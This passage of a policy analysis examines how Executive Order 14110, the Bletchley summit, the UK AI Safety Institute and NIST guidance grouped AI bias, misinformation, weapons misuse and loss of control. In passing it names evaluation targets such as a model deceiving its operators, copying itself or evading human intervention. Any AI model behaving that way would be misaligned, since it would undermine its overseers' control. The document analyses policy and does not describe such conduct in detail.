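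The administration presented the duty as a security measure. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a fact sheet from January, lists it first under "Managing Risks to Safety and Security". The same fact sheet lists work on racial bias in health care algorithms under a different heading, "Innovating AI for Good".

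### How discriminatory outputs could enter the reports

Once NIST issued its guidance on red-teaming, a company would have to report its model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing" based on that guidance. The list of four areas applied only until then, and the order does not explain what "relevant" means.

This could have brought bias into the reports that companies had to send to the Department of Commerce. Section 3(d) includes discriminatory outputs among the flaws that red teams look for. In section 4.1 Biden also told NIST to develop or coordinate guidelines for assessing the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use foundation models, and NIST already counted fairness as part of trustworthiness. If NIST had advised developers to check whether a model stereotypes women, a company that ran the check on a covered model might have had to report the result, along with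 a description of related measures, such as "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests". The company might reasonably suspect that the government wanted a better score, and it would have to change the model's answers to get one.

Good arguments support a narrower reading. The examples in section 3(d) describe red-teaming in general, and the definition does not require every test to cover all of them. "Relevant" could mean relevant to the dangers that make a model "dual-use". The legal basis also favours a focus on security, because a stereotype in a chatbot's story has little obvious connection to national defence. The drafters therefore probably did not mean to collect reports on bias, but the text did not rule it out. The department's proposed permanent rule, in the Federal Register (2024), repeated the definition almost word for word, including discriminatory outputs.

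Even on the broadest reading, the order only required companies to report information to the government. It set no standard for acceptable answers from a model and no penalty for biased ones. The reporting requirement also applied to few companies. In September 2024, the Department of Commerce estimated that between zero and fifteen exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters.

### Labels for synthetic content

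Executive Order 14110 moved bias away from the heading of safety and labelling towards it. In July, watermarking had been a commitment under Trust. In the order, it appears in principle 2(a), on safety and security, and in section 4.5, "Reducing the Risks Posed by Synthetic Content", next to the measures on biological weapons.

"Synthetic content" means images, video, audio or text that an algorithm has generated or significantly modified. The order's definition of watermarking also includes text, which the July commitment did not cover. Mowshowitz points out that such a watermark need not be visible, because a computer could detect it.

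Section 4.5 sets out a sequence of reports and guidance:

1. Within 240 days, the commerce secretary was to report on existing tools and standards for tracing where content came from, labelling synthetic content and detecting it. The report was also to cover ways to stop AI from producing sexual images of children, or intimate images of real people without their consent.
2. Within another 180 days, the secretary was to turn the report into guidance on tools and practices.
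3. Within 180 days after that, the White House budget office was to tell agencies how to label and authenticate the content that they themselves publish.
4. The council that writes federal purchasing rules was to consider amending them to take account of the guidance.

If every step had taken the full time allowed, the budget office's instructions would have been due in June 2025, five months after a new president revoked the order.

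These steps, like the July commitment on watermarks, do not deal with whether content is true. A genuine government video could contain a false statement and still pass an authenticity check. Section 4.5 does address preventing certain outputs, but only sexual images of children and intimate images of real people, which do harm whether or not anyone believes they are real. The order did not require private companies to watermark anything. Mowshowitz, who favoured a requirement, thought the administration clearly expected to impose one later.

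The order's most direct language about misleading output is in section 10, on the government's own use of AI. There Biden told the budget office to give agencies recommendations on testing generative AI and on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". This list groups bias, falsehood and safety together, and "inflammatory" is a word that content moderators might use. The recommendations covered AI that agencies used, such as a chatbot that answers tax questions. A company that wanted to sell to the government might well adjust its product to suit them, but the order did not apply them to the versions it offered the public.

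### An invented chatbot and an invented hiring tool

Two imaginary products show how the provisions worked. One company trains a general-purpose chatbot with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the main threshold. The chatbot has hundreds of billions of parameters and is good at finding weaknesses in software, so it fits the definition of a dual-use foundation model. Another company sells a program that only ranks job applicants, and a federal contractor uses it for hiring. Training the program took 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of the threshold.

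| | Chatbot | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Report on training and security | Required | Not required |
| Report on red-teaming | Required for tests in the four areas, then for "relevant" tests under NIST guidance | Not required |
| Testing for bias | Not required | Not required |
| Guidance under section 7 | None aimed at the developer | Labor Department guidance for the employer |
| Watermark or label | Not required | Not required |
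| Government approval before release | Not required | Not required |

Suppose the chatbot company tests its model early in 2024 and finds two problems. The chatbot can help a beginner get dangerous DNA past a supplier's screening, and it writes reference letters that praise men for their ability and women for their kindness. The company has to report the DNA result and anything it has done about it, but not the letters. After NIST's guidance, the letters might become reportable if the guidance covered such tests and they counted as "relevant". The order does not make the company fix either problem or delay the release, before or after the guidance.

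The hiring tool ranks qualified women below less qualified men. Its maker doesn't have to report to the government, because the tool is far too small and narrow for section 4.2 to apply. The employer can consult the Labor Department's guidance once it is published, and a rejected applicant can complain under the same anti-discrimination laws as before the order. If a federal agency used the tool for its own hiring, section 10 would add protections. It required the budget office to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights, including, where appropriate, checks for discrimination, notice to the people affected and a chance to have a human reconsider the decision.

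The employer might also replace the tool with the chatbot and ask it to rank the same applicants. The chatbot's developer would keep sending its reports to the Department of Commerce, and the interim list would not require those reports to mention hiring. The employer would still be responsible under civil rights law for any discrimination in the rankings.

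## Why Washington joined the risks and the UK summit ranked them

Executive Order 14110 covered weapons and discrimination in separate sections, but Biden could have issued separate orders. On 1 November 2023, two days after he signed it, the UK government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and kept bias largely off the agenda. The two governments defined AI safety in almost the same way, but they had different tasks. Biden was setting policy for the whole federal government, and his allies wanted different things from that policy, while British officials were planning a two-day meeting for about 100 people.

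### The groups behind the civil rights provisions

In July 2023 the White House announced it was preparing an executive order on AI. The Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, and eight other organisations wrote to Biden and Harris about the order on 3 August. The signatories included the NAACP, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Public Citizen and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They wanted the order to protect the public from AI's "current and potential harms" and to centre on civil rights, privacy and equity.

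Their main request was that Biden make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights compulsory for federal agencies and for the contractors and grantees that agencies pay. They also asked him to:

- stop the government from using any AI system without evidence that it was "effective, safe, and nondiscriminatory"
- apply the rules to law enforcement and national security agencies, with no exemptions
- require agencies to submit plans within 90 days and to carry them out fully within a year of the order
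- create a body such as a White House council on AI to coordinate the work

The groups regarded bias as a kind of malfunction, and wrote that biased systems are "broken and not fit for purpose". On this view, a hiring program that rejects qualified women is as faulty as one that loses applications, and the same checks before purchase should catch both problems. This is a reason to test for bias and safety together, at least in software that makes decisions about people.

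The groups mainly wanted the government to limit its own use of AI. None of their requests concerned the opinions that a chatbot expresses to the public, and the letter contains nothing about misinformation, biological weapons, cyber attacks or loss of control.

Biden gave the groups part of what they wanted. He cited the Blueprint in the order but did not make it binding. He did order minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights, and he set up a White House AI Council chaired by Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff for policy. The groups had sent copies of their letter to Reed, to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and to the heads of economic, domestic and science policy, so it went to officials responsible for security as well as those responsible for civil rights.

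### What is known about the drafting

Most public information about the drafting comes from aides to Biden and to former president Barack Obama, who were describing their own side's work. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, that the White House faced "significant pressure from Democratic allies". Labour and civil rights groups wanted the administration's policies to reflect their concerns about the harm AI was already doing. Biden had met civil society advocates in San Francisco in June and told them to take as long as they needed. Harris held a meeting in July to discuss AI's risks, including discrimination, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor, and Civil Rights Leaders*.

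Biden himself seems to have worried most about deception. Reed told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software could clone a voice from three seconds of recording. Biden feared that scammers would phone older Americans in a relative's voice. According to Boak and O'Brien, the prospect of fake images and audio led him to prioritize labels and watermarks. That helps explain the order's section on synthetic content, and it suggests that Biden was thinking more of impersonation and fraud than of disputed political claims. He also believed that the government had acted too late on social media, but the harm the reporters mention there is to young people's mental health.

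Biden put the risks in one executive order but still ranked them by urgency through its deadlines, which makes the American approach look closer to the British one. According to the same report, an official told journalists that agencies would have between 90 and 365 days for their tasks, and that those on safety and security had the earliest deadlines. For example, the commerce secretary's deadline for requiring developers' reports came about nine months before the attorney general's deadline for the report on criminal justice.

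Obama's part is harder to judge. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, ABC News, 2023) cites an aide who said Obama met AI industry leaders and pressed them on bias and discrimination as well as national security. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's AI approach* adds that he joined conversations with Reed and other senior staff at Biden's request. Landers and Barr do not identify any passage of the order as his. Bias had been in federal AI documents since the Blueprint, so he probably encouraged a choice the administration had already made.

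Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, explained the order's breadth in Popular Science's *Here’s what to know about President Biden’s sweeping AI executive order* by comparing AI policy to a decathlon, in which an athlete cannot choose which events to enter. He listed safety and security, civil rights, protection for workers and consumers, and competition among the events. The comparison suits the order's structure, because a decathlon combines separate tests of skill into one total score.

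Outside observers were less flattering. Karen Hao and Matteo Wong, in The Atlantic, saw the order as a merger of papers by contrasting groups. The think tank CEPA described the order as an attempt to satisfy people who feared a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons, people who wanted to stay ahead of China, and people worried about chatbots and fake videos. It noted that some critics thought the order might satisfy none of them.

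Pressure from allies is a good explanation for the order's section on civil rights, but a weaker one for its definition of red-teaming, which puts discriminatory outputs beside harmful ones. None of the nine groups had asked for that definition. The drafters may have followed the July commitments, which already included bias in the companies' testing programme.

### Harris's "full spectrum" of risk

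Harris made the most explicit case for joining the risks. She spoke to about 250 guests at the US Embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she was due at Bletchley Park. In the White House's transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she begins with AI-enabled cyber attacks and with biological weapons that could endanger millions of people. She agreed that these threats, which people often call existential, demand global action. She then argued that other threats were already doing harm and "also feel existential" to many people. She gave four examples:

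- An older man loses his health care plan because of a faulty algorithm.
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images made with AI.
- A young father goes to prison wrongly because of biased facial recognition.
- People around the world cannot tell fact from fiction because of a flood of AI-enabled misinformation and disinformation, which Harris called existential for democracy.

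She therefore argued that to define AI safety, governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including both threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people. She added that AI would be truly safe only if governments managed all of these dangers.

The order does not define safety, so Harris went further by defining it to include bias and misinformation as well as catastrophic risks. A vice president's speech has no legal force, but the administration wanted people to notice this part of it. The White House press office told journalists in its *ICYMI* summary that Harris had "defined AI safety". In the same speech, she announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing the safety of AI models. Given her definition, listeners could reasonably expect the institute to test for bias and misinformation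 too.

Harris's four examples have less in common than the definition implies. Only the facial recognition case is clearly about bias. The health care algorithm would be a problem even if its errors affected every group equally, and the deepfakes are one person's abuse of another. Misinformation is the only example that may involve lawful speech whose truth people dispute. Harris also changed the meaning of "existential" from a danger to humanity's survival to a disaster in one person's life. Her examples are good evidence that these harms matter, but not that the same people should test for them or that the same rules would prevent them.

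In notes that the White House gave to the travelling press, an unnamed official wrote that "many voices" wanted governments and companies to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). Harris would use her time in the UK to argue that they must also address harms such as bias, discrimination and misinformation. She had often asked of catastrophic threats, "existential to whom?" The official did not name the Bletchley summit as a target, but the place and the date suggest it.

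In the notes, the official also described Harris's vision as one in which "we restrict the spread of mis and disinformation". That phrase is more useful to people who make the censorship charge than anything in the speech. Harris did not say it at the embassy. She spoke of making democracies stronger, and the closest measure she mentioned was tools to help consumers tell whether AI had made a sound or an image. Such tools leave a false video in circulation, while restricting its spread means removing it or showing it to fewer people. The official did not explain who would do this or how.

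### The UK's broad definition and narrow agenda

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, set out the plan and was last updated the day before the summit opened. It noted that AI safety has no universally agreed definition, and suggested "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". The harms could be deliberate or accidental, could be physical, psychological, economic or of other kinds, and could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world. This definition covers nearly everything in Harris's "full spectrum".

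The officials then narrowed the subject. The summit would deal with frontier AI, along with a few specialised systems that could be equally dangerous, and would focus on two kinds of risk:

- **Misuse:** someone uses new AI capabilities to carry out a biological or cyber attack, develop dangerous technologies or interfere with critical systems.
- **Loss of control:** an advanced system does not follow the values and intentions that people meant it to have.

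They wrote that this was "not to minimise" wider risks to society, including misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. They thought those risks were best handled through existing international processes, such as work at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process, and through each country's own policies, such as the UK's white paper on AI regulation. They saw misuse and loss of control at the frontier as newer problems that urgently needed international discussion, and they didn't want the summit to duplicate work that others had begun.

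The UK ranked topics for one meeting and assigned the rest elsewhere, so it did not claim that bias was outside AI safety. This is a sensible way to plan a short event, but whether it served people harmed by biased systems depended on how much the other processes achieved. The UK's white paper, for example, relied on existing regulators to apply general principles and did not propose a new law.

### Where the UK line blurred

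The separation was less clear in the UK's other documents from around the summit. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the government published beforehand, has three headings for individual risks: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms come first and include a degraded information environment, disruption to jobs, and bias. The paper explains that deleting race and gender from training data generally does not prevent bias, because a model can infer them from names, locations and other details.

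The part on information goes further into matters of opinion than anything in Biden's order. It lists possible harms such as increasing political divisiveness and "promoting skewed or radical views" through sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A government that acted against these harms would have to decide which views are skewed. But the officials described the paper as a basis for discussion, not a policy position, and its main conclusion is that the risks need more research. They also warned that watermarks were not yet fully reliable, and that the new bodies needed to verify content could give more power to the big companies involved.

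The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the chairs, covers eight roundtables held on 1 November. Four dealt with types of risk: misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the discussion on society, which covered online safety, disruption of elections and global inequality. Her group's summary describes the risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Harris also called this kind of harm "existential" that day.

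The group also recommended building on "known solutions in the fields of trust and safety". The phrase "trust and safety" appears in the July commitments and in Biden's order too, but in a session on elections and online safety it more plausibly refers to content moderation. The summary does not specify which solutions the participants meant. The UK published it as chair of the summit, not as government policy.

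The summit ranked catastrophic risk above harm to society, but its participants used the word "existential" with more confidence about democracy than about AI escaping human control. Participants in the roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk", and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. They also thought there was too little evidence to rule out such a danger from future models.

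### How the Bletchley Declaration ranked the risks

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In an early paragraph on AI in daily life, including housing, jobs, education and justice, the countries recognised the need to address a list of issues that included fairness, safety and "bias mitigation" as separate items. They also noted that AI could manipulate content or generate deceptive content. They called all these issues "critically important" and said addressing them was urgent.

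The next paragraph begins with the "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. The countries mentioned intentional misuse, problems of control, and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about cases where frontier AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation". They called understanding these risks "especially urgent". Their agenda for further cooperation covered only frontier risk. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of it and to develop policies and safety tests in response.

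The Declaration kept bias and catastrophic risk apart but included disinformation in both categories. British officials had assigned misinformation to other processes in their introduction, yet the Declaration mentioned disinformation in the same sentence as biotechnology, without explaining how it could cause catastrophic harm. The Declaration also shows that Washington could accept a ranking. The United States agreed to it in the same week that Harris argued against an overriding focus on catastrophe, and the text doesn't contradict her, because it affirms that the other issues are important too.

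### The new UK institute's remit

The UK distinguished least clearly between bias and catastrophic risk on 2 November, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched its AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test frontier models for "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely. Two days earlier, officials had still described bias and misinformation as matters for other processes. A US House committee report later cited the institute's remit in support of the censorship charge. The UK renamed the body the AI Security Institute in 2025.

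The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives four priorities for early tests:

1. **Dual-use capabilities:** help with cyber crime, biological or chemical science, weapons acquisition, persuasion and large disinformation campaigns.
2. **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, effects on democracy and systemic discrimination.
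3. **System safety and security:** how well a model's safeguards and defences withstand attack.
4. **Loss of control:** a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to people's attempts to intervene.

The institute covered all these risks but tested for each separately. It was not a regulator, and officials wrote that it would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions about release. It could therefore tell ministers and the company that a model gave biased answers, but it had no power to make the company change them.

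The documents of that week placed the risks as follows:

| Document | Bias | False or deceptive content | Weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's speech | Part of AI safety | Part of AI safety | Part of AI safety |
| UK introduction to the summit | Left to other processes | Left to other processes | The summit's focus |
| Bletchley Declaration | Among the issues of daily life | Among the issues of daily life, and also among frontier risks | Among frontier risks |
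| UK institute's founding paper | Under societal impacts | Under societal impacts and dual-use capabilities | Under dual-use capabilities and loss of control |

### Whether present and future harms need the same work

Many people who welcomed the breadth of Biden's order thought that present harms came first. In the AI Now Institute's *Biden signs executive order to oversee and invest in AI*, managing director Sarah Myers West argues that governments cannot deal with AI's future risks unless they deal adequately with its present ones. This is plausible for general skills, since a government that has learned to demand evidence from developers, record incidents and test software independently can do the same with a more dangerous system later. It is less plausible for specialised work, because ten years of investigating biased tenant screening does not teach an official how to tell whether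 a model could help someone make a virus.

The argument is stronger as a point about evidence. Boak and O'Brien mention that facial recognition performs unevenly across racial groups and is linked to mistaken arrests, whereas participants at Bletchley could not agree that loss of control was possible. NIST defines risk by both likelihood and severity, so a common harm to some people and an unlikely harm to millions can both deserve attention. The definition doesn't settle which deserves more, because nobody has a reliable probability for the catastrophe.

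Shared testing is a more practical reason for joining the risks. Testers checking for discrimination and testers checking whether a model would help someone with weapons may need access to the same unreleased model, and a government would waste effort by negotiating that access twice. The UK institute could build one team of engineers and one set of secure computers for all four of its priorities.

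The tests differ more. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes "human uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps someone with a harmful task compared with existing tools such as internet search. For example, one group of volunteers might plan a laboratory procedure with a chatbot while another uses a search engine. If experts find the first group's plans much better, the chatbot has increased the danger. A study of bias instead compares how the chatbot treats different people. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government expected to do some of its work on societal impacts after a model's release, using usage records and incident reports. Tests for help with weapons are most useful before release. Some of them also require secret knowledge, and the government pointed out that for this reason only governments can run tests on national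 security issues.

The two kinds of work also tend to attract different people. Bristow and colleagues pointed out that both camps want regulation, but they can agree on that and still work apart. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship at major machine learning conferences and found that most collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. A joint institute might bring the fields together. The UK did this when it asked both Paul Christiano, known for research on keeping advanced AI under control, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI, to comment on its discussion paper. But a joint institute could also hire mainly from one field and do the other's work badly.

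### Remedies and political support

The best reason to separate the risks is that they call for different remedies. If a hiring program wrongly rejects a woman, she needs to know that a program made the decision and have a way to challenge it. Publishing bias test results helps her, but publishing weapons test results could help an attacker. The rules also need to bind different organizations. The nine American groups wanted binding rules on the agencies and contractors that use AI, while a rule against help with biological weapons has to apply to the company that trains the model. A document can cover both risks under one heading, but a single rule for both would suit one of them poorly.

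Strictly separating the risks also causes problems, because some harms belong in both categories. The UK's founding paper lists "human persuasion" under dual-use capabilities and "manipulation and persuasion" under societal impacts. The same ability could let a foreign government run thousands of fake accounts or let a chatbot talk a lonely user into a bad decision. Testers would want to measure the ability once, even if different agencies dealt with the consequences.

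Harms left out of a narrow agenda may also get less attention. Shortly before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter to Sunak that the event concentrated on remote dangers and gave too little place to the workers and communities that AI already affected. British officials could answer that other processes covered those harms, and that they had held events with outside groups before the summit. That answer defends the choice of topics better than the choice of guests, because heads of AI companies could speak directly to ministers at Bletchley, while many of the people the letter described had to send comments beforehand.

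A narrow agenda probably made international agreement easier. China and the United States both have reasons to fear a biological attack, but they would find it very hard to agree on what counts as disinformation. They could both accept the Declaration's brief mention of disinformation because it did not define the word or commit them to any particular action against it.

In Washington, by contrast, Biden gained support by including civil rights, because groups that might have attacked an order on security alone had reason to defend this one. But Boak and O'Brien describe those groups as Democratic allies. Republicans who disliked the administration's equity policies, or who had spent years arguing with social media companies about moderation, had a reason to oppose an order that also required reports on biological weapons. A future president who objected to the civil rights section could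 revoke the reporting requirement along with it.

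## How agencies carried the grouping into guidance and testing

In 2024, federal agencies turned Executive Order 14110 into more detailed documents. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote rules for the government's own use of AI. NIST published a broad guide to the risks of generative AI, and its new AI Safety Institute drafted a narrower one on deliberate misuse. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent version of the order's reporting requirement.

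| Document | How it grouped the risks | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-24-10 (March 2024) | Shared checks for rights and safety, plus extra checks for discrimination | Federal agencies |
| Generative AI Profile, AI 600-1 (July 2024) | Weapons, bias and misinformation in one list of twelve risks | Nobody |
| Misuse guide, AI 800-1 (drafts of July 2024 and January 2025) | Weapons and cyber attacks included, bias left to other guidance | Nobody |
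| Commerce reporting rule (proposed September 2024) | Discriminatory outputs in the definition of red-teaming, but not among the test results it named | Nobody, because the department did not finish it |

### Rights and safety in the government's own AI

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, has separate categories for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the first includes AI that controls physical movements, such as a robot working beside people in a school or a medical setting. The ACLU quoted part of the definition of the second, which covers AI with a "legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect" on matters such as civil rights and equal opportunities. The law firm Seyfarth noted that OMB presumed a very broad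 list of employment uses to be rights-impacting.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply a set of minimum practices to both kinds of AI, or stop using it until they did. They had to assess its benefits and risks, test it in realistic conditions, have people who had not developed it review the results, and keep monitoring it. For rights-impacting AI, an agency also had to:

- check whether the system used data about race, age or another legally protected characteristic, or might use other data as a substitute
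- compare its performance across demographic groups
- reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decreased equity
- consult affected communities, notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human

A hospital robot would therefore go through the shared checks, and a program that ranks job applicants would go through both sets. OMB covered the risks in one memo and put them under one official in each agency, but it gave discrimination its own test. An agency had to try to reduce any disparity that decreased equity, but it had to stop using the system only if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

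OMB also treated content moderation as one of the dangers in this memo, presuming that AI was rights-impacting if an agency used it to block, remove, hide or limit the reach of protected speech. An agency that wanted to use AI to moderate the public's posts would have had to meet the stricter requirements.

The memo had large exceptions. It did not cover AI in national security systems, although the nine civil rights groups that wrote to Biden in August 2023 had asked for no such exemption. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, and OMB could grant extensions of up to a year. Cody Venzke of the ACLU called the memo an important step but said harmful uses by national security agencies and state governments remained "largely unchecked".

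M-24-10 did not regulate products that companies offered the public. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace the memo to a decade of advocacy by civil society, academics and industry, which first produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. That history helps explain why the memo's most detailed tests concern discrimination. OMB's later memo "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10 but again tells agencies to maintain safeguards for civil rights.

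### Twelve risks in one list

In July 2024 NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, the companion to its 2023 risk framework that the order had requested. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST linked each risk to characteristics of trustworthy AI from the 2023 framework's list, which includes "safe".

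| Risk | What it covers, in brief | Linked to "safe"? |
|---|---|---|
| **CBRN information or capabilities** | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents confidently | Yes |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm, hateful or stereotyping content | Yes |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data | Yes |
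| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions | Yes |
| **Harmful bias or homogenization** | Discrimination, unequal performance, overly uniform outputs | No |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on AI or emotional attachment to it | Yes |
| **Information integrity** | Misinformation and disinformation | Yes |
| Information security | Help with hacking, and attacks on AI systems themselves | Yes |
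| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works | No |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, intimate images without consent | Yes |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or poorly checked parts from other suppliers | Yes |

Weapons come first in NIST's list only because it is alphabetical. NIST left each organisation to rank the risks itself. It linked misinformation, but not bias, to safety. The July 2023 commitments might suggest the reverse, since they put bias under Safety and watermarks under Trust. Bias still overlaps with safety in NIST's list, because a model that produces stereotypes also falls under hateful content, which NIST did link to safety.

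In a footnote, NIST suggested another way to sort the twelve risks. It would group bias with confabulation as technical faults of a model, and treat weapons, cyber attacks and threats to information integrity as human misuse. This is a better guide to remedies than the alphabetical list, because developers have to consider what a hostile user would try when they test for disinformation or weapons, but not when they test for unequal performance.

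The profile covers fewer catastrophic risks than its first category implies. NIST included only risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, so the profile has no category for loss of human control. On biological weapons, the profile cited research that found the language models of the time gave little help beyond an ordinary internet search.

### What NIST suggested about misinformation and bias

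NIST repeatedly used the word "misinformation", which is absent from the July commitments and the order. NIST defined it as false, inaccurate or misleading content that someone may produce or spread without meaning to. As an example of the damage, NIST cited a fake picture of a Pentagon explosion that caused a brief fall in the stock market.

More than 200 suggested actions follow the list of risks. Several concern false content:

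- use tools that can "identify patterns associated with misinformation or manipulation"
- check output for "harmful content, potential misinformation, and CBRN-related or NCII content" (NCII means intimate images shared without consent)
- use fact-checking techniques to verify what a model generates
- install filters against "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content"

The second action combines misinformation and weapons in a single check of a model's output. The fourth goes furthest because it asks developers to prevent false content, which neither the commitments nor the order had asked private companies to do. NIST explained that such a filter could follow fixed rules or use another AI model to flag problematic requests and answers. Either way, someone has to decide what counts as false. That is much harder for a disputed claim about an election or an epidemic than for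 an invented court case, and NIST supplied no standard for distinguishing the two kinds of case.

Most of NIST's own examples are easy cases, such as a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, or citations that a model makes up to support an answer. Many of the actions it tagged "information integrity" concern provenance, such as recording where an image came from or measuring how often a watermark detector is wrong. None of these actions names a political opinion that a model should avoid. But NIST also told organisations to reconsider how much risk they would accept in view of threats to public information, "including impacts on democratic processes". It suggested a plan to halt any system whose risks were unacceptable, and tagged that plan with weapons, information security and information integrity.

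The advice on bias also covered what models produce. NIST observed that image generators asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges showed too few women, members of racial minorities and disabled people. It recommended standard tests for stereotypes, and red-teaming with vague prompts such as "leader" or "bad guys" to see whom the model depicts. Developers could then adjust the data or the training to reduce the bias. The profile's advice on changing the output went further than the companies' 2023 promise to prioritise research on the problem.

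NIST also widened the order's definition of red-teaming by adding "inaccurate" outputs to the harmful and discriminatory ones. A red team using this definition would look for factual errors as well as bias and danger.

All of this was voluntary. NIST called the actions it listed suggestions, wrote that not every action applies to every organisation, and had no power to punish a company that ignored them.

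### A separate guide to deliberate misuse

On 26 July 2024, the AI Safety Institute released a draft with a narrower scope, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), numbered AI 800-1, which is about people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) counts the draft among five products that the Commerce Department announced 270 days after the order. The institute wrote that it did not address "other important risks from foundation models, such as bias, discrimination, and hallucination", and it referred readers to the Blueprint, the 2023 framework and the Generative AI Profile for those risks.

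The draft describes a procedure for developers:

1. Before building a model, list who might misuse it, for what task and with which of its capabilities.
2. Estimate how much the model would help compared with tools that such people already have.
3. Decide how much risk is unacceptable, and plan the safeguards and security needed to stay below that level.
4. Measure the risk and confirm that the safeguards are adequate before release.
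5. Watch for misuse afterwards, and publish suitable information about the process.

This works well for weapons, because a developer can run an uplift study and withhold the model if it helps novices too much, but it works badly for most bias, which usually involves no malicious actor or hostile task to put in the first step. The institute did include some intentional present-day harms, namely sexual images of children and intimate images of real people. It also mentioned models that "aid deception and obfuscation", a phrase adapted from the order's definition of a dual-use model, where it refers to evading human control. The draft's examples do not include misinformation.

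The institute issued a second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. The draft incorporated comments from more than 70 experts, according to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), an article that was later updated. It added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber attacks, and a rule that developers should count only the additional risk a model creates. It no longer named bias among its exclusions and said more generally that it did not address all important risks. Its subject was still deliberate misuse. Both drafts were voluntary, and in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* NIST invited comments until 15 March 2025, nearly two months after Biden left office.

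The choice of subject mattered because NIST's guidance on red-teaming would help determine which test results companies had to report under the order. NIST wrote AI 800-1 in response to the order's request for that guidance, and the Generative AI Profile in response to a different instruction. If the final version had resembled either draft, companies would have had little reason to send the government the results of bias tests.

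### The unfinished reporting rule

The Commerce Department first used the reporting power on 26 January 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September the bureau proposed a rule in the Federal Register to make the reports regular. Each quarter, a company that planned a training run above the order's main threshold within six months would notify the bureau by email. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Models trained mainly on biological data would get a separate survey.

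The department copied the order's definition of red-teaming, but when it explained which red-teaming results it needed, it named the order's four interim areas, which do not include bias. Its reasons were military and industrial. Aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could disable them or use them to help build weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the same reasons, and did not cite fairness, when it announced the proposal.

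The operative text was broader than the explanation, referring to "relevant AI red-team testing" without repeating the four areas. The bureau's questions also "may not be limited to" the listed topics, so an official could have asked about a test for stereotypes. The answer would have been confidential because the Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of such information. The proposal set no standard for a model's opinions or its treatment of different groups.

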